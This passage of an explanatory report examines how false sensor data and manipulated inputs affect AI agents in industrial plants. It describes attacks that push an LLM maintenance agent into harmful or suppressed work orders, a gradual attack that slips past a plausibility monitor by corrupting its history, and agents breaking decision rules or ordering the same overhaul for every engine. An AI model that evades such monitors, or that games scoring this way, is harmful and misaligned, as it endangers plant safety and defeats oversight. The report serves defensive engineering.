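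The second check therefore compares the agent's decision with that of a fixed rule, which uses the estimate and its margin of 27.9 cycles to choose between immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action. An estimate of 70 cycles gives a range of about 42 to 98, for which the rule requires an inspection. The agent's order doesn't match, so the check rejects it. The agent gets one more try with restricted choices, and if that fails, the case goes to a human planner.

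The paper appears to misprint part of this rule. As written, it requires immediate maintenance only when the top of the range is below 25 cycles, which would require an estimate below zero. The reported false alarms make sense only if the rule uses the bottom of the range, so that any estimate below about 53 cycles triggers immediate maintenance. This cautious rule makes false alarms easier to cause.

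Arunkumar and colleagues tested both checks with Qwen3-14B, an LLM with about 14 billion parameters, on 300 queries for each kind of attack. The sensor attack used the fixed pattern. The table shows how often this attack led to a harmful order, among engines where a harmful order was possible.

| Protection | Clean cases escalated | Harmful orders under the sensor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include the rule and warn of attacks | None possible | 54% |
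| Decision check alone | 0% | 88% |
| History check alone | 8% | 8% |
| Both checks | 8% | 12% |
| Both checks, with no second try | 46% | 8% |

The decision check alone led to much worse outcomes than instructions alone. The false readings had lowered the estimates so far that the rule required immediate maintenance in all 300 cases. With instructions alone, the agent ignored the rule in 102 of them and ordered an inspection, which did no harm. The decision check rejected those inspections because they did not match the rule, and on the second try the agent ordered the needless maintenance. A check that makes an agent act consistently with an estimate does so even when the estimate is false. This also explains why both checks together did slightly worse than the history check alone.

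Arunkumar and colleagues tested five LLMs on clean data. The models broke the rule in 41% to 65% of cases, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule required something else, so the agent's caution did not come from good judgement about the data. Because of these errors, removing the second try sends nearly half of all clean cases to a person.

Without the rule in its instructions, the agent gave no harmful orders under the sensor attack. This result could easily mislead a buyer, because the agent had ordered an overhaul in all 300 clean cases and the scoring did not count overhauls as harmful. An agent that orders the same work for every engine is unaffected by false readings, but it is useless for scheduling.

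Checking the agent's tool permissions and the source of its information did not help either. Harmful orders remained at 54% with a monitor that tracked both, because the agent was allowed to issue work orders and the false estimate had arrived through the normal channel.

### Corrupting the history gradually

The strong results depend on an accurate history. If an attacker keeps each false estimate just within the threshold, the check accepts it and adds it to the history used for the next comparison. After enough small steps, the median itself is false. The retrained pump alarm failed in the same way.

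Against a persistent attacker of this kind, the check with 30 past estimates left 63.8% of healthy windows open to a false alarm, compared with 4.6% for a single-step attack. The fixed range left all of them open. Shorter histories did worse, at 84.8% with ten estimates and 86.8% with five, because the median shifts toward the false values once about half of the entries are false. That takes only three false entries in a history of five, compared with about fifteen in a history of thirty.

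The monitor did not reduce suppression by the persistent attacker, who could still cancel maintenance in 22.1% of the cases close to failure, the same share as with no monitor, because the model sets that limit, not the check. The fall from 15.1% to zero therefore applies only to a single false step checked against a clean history.

The figures are upper limits because this attacker was deliberately made powerful enough to place each estimate anywhere within its reach. Cruder attacks did less well. When the fixed pattern ran continuously, the check escalated every engine at least once before any harmful order, although 14.2% of healthy windows still ended in a false alarm. A gradual attack also leaves a trace in the accepted estimates, which fall steadily and faster than the engine can age.

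A possible remedy is to update the history only after a person has inspected the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's reach fell from 63.8% to 48.0%, with no increase in clean escalations. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because the reference became too old to track the engine closely. Inspections help only if they are frequent, and frequent inspections would reduce a plant's savings from predictive maintenance.

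### The cost of escalating clean cases

Arunkumar and colleagues assume each escalation takes 30 minutes of a planner's time at $90 an hour, or $45. In a hypothetical plant that makes one decision a day for each of 200 machines, escalating 2.7% of clean cases would mean about five escalations a day and less than three hours of work. The 8% in the agent experiment would mean 16 a day, enough to fill a planner's working day. The experiment's share was higher because all its engines had already begun to wear, and the model's estimates are noisier once wear begins. A plant with old equipment would likely have a share closer to 8%.

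A stricter threshold requires more labour and adds little protection against a persistent attacker. The table shows this trade-off for a history of five estimates.

| Target for clean escalations | Threshold | Added cost per clean decision | Healthy windows the persistent attacker reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.2 cycles | $1.33 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 15.2 cycles | $2.90 | 84.0% |
| 20% | 10.8 cycles | $7.44 | 77.5% |

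The agent's second try involves a similar trade-off. It saves planners a lot of time on clean data, but it is dangerous when an attacker has quietly raised the estimate for a failing engine. The agent might order an inspection that could find the fault, but the decision check would then push it towards no action. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure costs $50,000. They estimate that the expected cost of such an attack is $840 per decision with both checks and a second try, compared with $205 without the second try. They suggest dropping the second try for engines close to the maintenance limit, but have not tested this.

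An attacker could also try to cause escalations rather than avoid them. False readings designed to do this made the check escalate 96.1% of cases, enough to overwhelm the planners. The agent then issues no wrong orders, but it does hardly any work. ConfGuard has no defence against this attack, though the attack would be obvious because the escalation rate is so far above the 5% target.

### What the check has to trust

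The history check cannot detect a constant error. If a model has learned from work orders closed 12 days late, its estimates are 12 days too high but still fall by one day each day, so the score stays near zero. Similarly, when two flow meters are shifted by the same amount, their false readings agree with each other and with the physics. Runtime manipulation that begins with a machine's first recorded estimate could also pass the check, because there would be no accurate history to compare the estimates with.

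Repairs add a further difficulty that does not arise with the C-MAPSS engines. A new bearing increases a machine's actual remaining life, so a plant would have to reset the history after each repair. A false repair record could then erase the accurate history needed to detect a falsely raised estimate.

The design also assumes that an attacker cannot change the prediction model, the clean histories that set the threshold, the decision rule or the monitor's software. Arunkumar and colleagues would keep the checks and their settings in a protected control system on the historian side, away from the agent. This is reasonable if the threat is a false sensor reading or a misleading document, but an intruder who already controls the historian side could falsify both the evidence and the check on it.

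## Protecting the data and limiting what the AI can change

Plausibility checks work best when the records and settings they rely on are accurate, so a plant also needs to protect its data and limit what an AI system can do when false data gets through. These controls run from the sensor to the safety instrumented system.

### Signing a reading at the sensor

A sensor can attach a short code, called a tag, to every reading it sends. In one common scheme the sensor and the receiver hold the same secret key, and the sensor calculates

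tag = F(key, sensor name, sequence number, value).

Nobody can compute the output of the function F without the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the reading if the two tags differ. In the invented compressor plant, if someone changes the oil sensor's 68 °C to 61 °C on its way to the historian, the tag no longer matches the reading. A repeated sequence number shows that someone has resent an old reading, and a skipped number shows that a reading is missing.

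Signing lets the receiver detect changes made to a reading after it was signed, but not a measurement that was already wrong. If a sensor has drifted 7 degrees low, it signs 61 °C when the true temperature is 68 °C, and the receiver accepts it. The false readings at Texas City came from the level transmitter itself, so a valid signature would only have made them more convincing.

Each tag also covers only one reading, so if the historian averages 60 readings, none of their tags can verify the average. The plant must either keep the original readings or have the historian sign the average, in which case the signature is only as trustworthy as the historian.

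CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, states that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Zero trust means trusting no user or device by default and assuming that an intruder is already inside the network. The guide generally prioritizes signing over encryption. Encryption can delay time-critical messages, whereas signed but unencrypted readings stay readable even if a certificate expires, so the process can keep running.

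Plants keep equipment for decades, and old sensors cannot calculate a tag. Some newer equipment can, but according to CISA the feature is often off, to simplify integration or to keep old devices working. For devices that cannot sign, the guide recommends a gateway that carries their messages inside a protected connection. The connection between the sensor and the gateway remains unprotected, so a gateway in the sensor's cabinet protects far more of the path than one in the control room. Software can also check for a device that reports too often, which may mean that a second source is sending messages in its name. That check needs no change to the sensor, but it would miss a false value that arrives on schedule.

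### Permission to edit records

CISA suggests separate read and write permissions for individual data points in controllers. The same idea suits a historian: planners can read a bearing's vibration data, but only the collecting software can add to it and only a few named engineers can correct it. An intruder who takes over a planner's account can then read the history but not alter it. ISA/IEC 62443, the international series of security standards for industrial control systems, also lists system integrity and control over use among its foundational requirements.

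Permissions do not stop an authorised engineer from making a mistaken correction, or the collecting software from supplying a false value. Permissions also need to cover settings such as deadbands, averaging periods and units.

Operators sometimes share a privileged account, which weakens this control because the log identifies the account but not the person. Emergency access also weakens the control, but CISA insists on it because a locked-out operator could be more dangerous than an intruder. The guide recommends limiting how long emergency accounts last and auditing them strictly.

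### Making later changes visible

An append-only archive keeps every version of a record and adds each correction as a new entry. If a laboratory result for Monday's sample arrived on Thursday, it would carry both dates, so an engineer could reconstruct which data were available to a model on Tuesday.

To reveal tampering with the archive itself, software can link the records in a chain:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

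The hash function H condenses each record and the previous fingerprint into a new short fingerprint. If someone alters or deletes record 500, fingerprint 500 and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the historian could recalculate the whole chain, so the plant has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to somewhere that cannot be overwritten from the historian. With a daily copy, an intruder could still rewrite records made since the last copy without being detected, but changes to older records would show up when the chain is checked against the copies.

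The chain protects a record only after it is stored. A value that was false on arrival stays in the archive with an intact fingerprint, and readings dropped by compression never enter the chain. The control works best against someone who wants to alter stored data before a retraining or hide evidence after a failure.

### Sending data out in one direction

When an AI system runs outside the plant network, its connection to that network could let an intruder in. Both sets of official guidance favour having the plant push data out. CISA lists data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer through intermediate stores that staff can audit. An intruder who took over the AI system could not use a one-way connection to reach a controller.

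The same hardware passes false records to the AI as well as true ones. It also prevents the receiving system from requesting lost records, so the sender may need to transmit everything more than once. Setpoints cannot return by that route, so a person has to enter the AI's recommended setpoints, or the plant has to open and protect a second connection.

### Training sets and retraining

A versioned training set is a fixed copy of the data used to train one model, with a note of its sources and everything engineers removed. Versioning does not detect errors, so if all the work orders closed 12 days late, the copy keeps the late dates. But once someone discovers the mistake, the plant can identify every model trained on those records and return to an earlier model.

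Requiring approval before retraining can prevent a model from being trained on bad data. CISA describes a process for configuration changes in which a board examines the engineering, safety, operational and maintenance effects, and staff take a full backup before and after the change. Retraining changes a model's behaviour at least as much as many configuration changes do, so the same process suits it well.

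Reviewers can miss a gradual change if they compare each new alarm level only with the previous one. In the invented pump example, automatic retraining raised the vibration alarm from 2.60 mm/s to 3.65 mm/s in three steps. A reviewer who looked only at the latest step would see a rise of 0.25 or 0.40 mm/s and might accept it, while one who compared the final level with the original would see a rise of 1.05 mm/s. A test on stored readings from confirmed failures would show the problem more directly, because the new alarm would respond later to faults that the old one caught. Neither comparison helps if the original model or the failure records were wrong from the start.

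Avoiding retraining out of caution lets a model go out of date, and CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend updating models with new plant data. ConfGuard's history check had the same problem when inspections were too rare to keep its trusted history current.

Engineers can retrain the model on schedule but run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks before acting on its output. Suppose a plant changes to a thicker lubricant and healthy pumps begin to vibrate more. The old model raises alarms and the new one does not. Inspecting a few of the disputed pumps would show whether the new model has adjusted to the lubricant or learned to treat a fault as normal. This takes staff time. A fast-growing fault could also do damage during the trial, so the old model's alarms should stay active until the reviewers decide.

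### Limits on setpoints

If the AI system can write setpoints, software between it and the controller can reject values outside a permitted range, steps that are too large, and commands to equipment the AI should not change. Such software rejected some commands in Joo and Kim's live trials, which is some evidence that these limits catch real errors. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, however, command and range limits alone prevented fewer stops than fixed rules that also checked the evidence for each action.

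A range has to allow for a false sensor as well as a bad decision. Where the controller shares the sensor,

highest permitted setpoint = process limit − largest sensor error that could go unnoticed.

If a vessel has a limit of 85 °C and its sensor could be off by 4 degrees without anyone noticing, the highest safe setpoint is 81 °C. A plant that earns more by running at 83 °C would have to give up that gain or install a better check on the sensor.

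Limiting the size of each change the AI can make mainly delays the harm. The invented reactor gives off 500 kW at 80 °C, and a false temperature led its AI system to cut the cooling water by a fifth. If the plant allowed a cut of no more than 5% without approval, the water would remove 475 kW of that heat instead of 400 kW.

| Event | Time after a 20% cut | Time after a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor reaches 85 °C | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
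| Maximum cooling can no longer stop the rise (about 86 °C) | 13 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Reactor reaches its 95 °C limit | 19 minutes | 33 minutes |

The middle row assumes that the cooling system can remove at most 750 kW, and the reaction's heat output exceeds that just below 86 °C. The smaller step doubles the time in which someone could still correct the mistake. It adds almost no time later on, since the last five degrees take about three minutes in both cases. The plant also needs a limit on the total change, or the AI system could reach the same 20% cut in several permitted steps.

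### Returning to conventional control

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. The plant then runs on ordinary automation or under manual control. The trigger should not depend only on the data the AI uses. In the reactor, software could compare the historian's temperature with the controller's and switch the AI off when the two differ by more than 2 degrees.

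Switching off the AI does not undo its changes. A controller that keeps the last setpoint it received will still hold the wrong water flow. Restoring the original flow may not be enough either. At 85 °C, the invented reaction gives off about 707 kW and the original flow removes only 500 kW, so the temperature would keep rising. Engineers have to work out a safe fallback setting (here, maximum cooling) in advance, for the conditions in which the plant is likely to need it.

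Falling back to conventional control removes the danger when only the AI's copy of the data is false. It protects much less when the controller uses the same false sensor reading, because conventional control then acts on the same error. For a maintenance model, the fallback is to resume inspections on fixed dates, which works only if the plant still has the crew and the spare parts.

The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. If a plant never practises switching to its fallback, the fallback may not work when it is needed. An attacker might also force the plant into fallback repeatedly. The operator would then lose the AI's savings, but that is much less serious than an overheated reactor.

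### Separate safety sensors

The last automatic protection is the safety instrumented system. If it shares no sensors or wiring with the rest of the plant, it can stop a process even when the AI, the controller and the operators' screens all receive a false reading. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, calls for enough separation from ordinary control to keep the safety function intact, and its 2016 edition added a security risk assessment. CISA also recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network.

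An independent safety system does not prevent slow damage that never reaches a trip limit, and it can still be attacked. CISA's list of past attacks on OT includes Trisis, malware that targeted safety systems. If an intruder reaches the safety network, the guide suggests that shutting down the plant may be the right response, because it limits the harm to financial loss.

Separate sensors cost money to buy, install and test, and no plant can duplicate all of them. An estimate of the avoided loss shows where they are worth having. In the earlier invented calculation, a 10% chance that false data also reached the protection raised the chance of damage from 0.006 to about 0.035 per episode. If false data reaches the AI system once in five years and an accident would cost $5 million, removing that shared path is worth

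(0.035 − 0.006) × 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $29,000 a year.

For a pump that costs $20,000 to replace, the same calculation gives about $116 a year, which would hardly pay for calibrating a sensor. A second temperature sensor is therefore much easier to justify on a reactor than on an ordinary pump, even without counting injuries. For cheaper equipment, CISA and ASD's ACSC propose training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, including portable measurements and their own senses. For example, a technician can detect a hot bearing housing by touch, without extra wiring.

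### Human review and its limits

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners on 3 December 2025 places final responsibility for safety with people. It recommends that plants review an AI's advice through their existing process for approving changes. For AI that acts on equipment directly, it warns that a problem can grow before operators notice, and suggests using thresholds or alternative sensors to determine when a person should step in. In the invented reactor, a person would have to be brought in within 13 minutes of a 20% cut.

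According to the guidance, operators should also log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any human user's. The logged inputs are especially useful for investigating false data. If the log shows that the model received 61 °C at ten o'clock and the historian now holds 68 °C, someone has since changed the archive, or the value changed on the way to the model. If both hold 61 °C, investigators still need an independent record of the bearing's temperature.

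The guidance concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. In practice, safety decisions may be hard to separate from ordinary operating decisions. For example, an LLM agent that adjusts a pressure setpoint at 3.0 bar is normally making an operating decision, but the same adjustment affects safety if the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low.

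One of the guidance's examples shows how easily planners can overlook suppression. In it, a fictional organisation wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, that equipment "could be replaced prematurely", and omits missed failures. It does require reliable failure detection, and elsewhere the guidance tells operators to understand a system's false negatives as well as its false positives. But the example's measures of success include a 15% cut in maintenance costs. A model that wrongly classified failing generators as healthy would reduce those costs at first, and would appear to succeed until one of the generators failed. An operator who adapted the example would benefit from also measuring the share of real failures that the model missed.

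Reviewers also tire, and according to the guidance, alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The guidance recommends that false alarms be rare and come with context. Raising the threshold for review reduces the reviewers' workload but lets larger errors through. It may be better to rank cases by consequence, so that a planner sees a proposed change to a reactor's cooling before a forecast for a spare pump. Supervisors can also include known bad recommendations in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Bahner and colleagues' training experiment gives some reason to expect these exercises to help.

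The guidance is voluntary and rests on engineering judgement. It reports no tests of these measures, so an operator cannot tell from it how many false readings or bad setpoints human review would stop.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among them. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026.

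The Act covers both ways false data can reach a model. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. But these duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and many industrial systems may not be.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. To qualify, a system must be a safety component used by an organisation that the authorities have designated as a critical entity. The invented chemical plants would fall outside this category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary, explains that the amendments moved AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime,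 and that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

Predictive maintenance is the hardest case. In draft examples from 2026, the European Commission treats an AI system that serves as a water-pressure sensor as a safety component. It excludes one that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems continue to work independently. Yet according to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the draft guidelines also count detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting those needs could directly compromise physical integrity. The Commission's reasoning holds while other safeguards are independent, but it becomes much weaker if an operator stops scheduled inspections because the model predicts no trouble.

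The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance, from the definition of a safety component. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An AI system that sets the pressure in a gas network could therefore qualify even if its maker sells it to save energy. It is unclear from the definition whether a model that calculates correctly from a false reading has malfunctioned.

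These duties may not apply to many current systems for years. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act will not cover high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, which run many waterworks, have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, although Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says it is unclear whether the amendments also delay the dates for these authorities.
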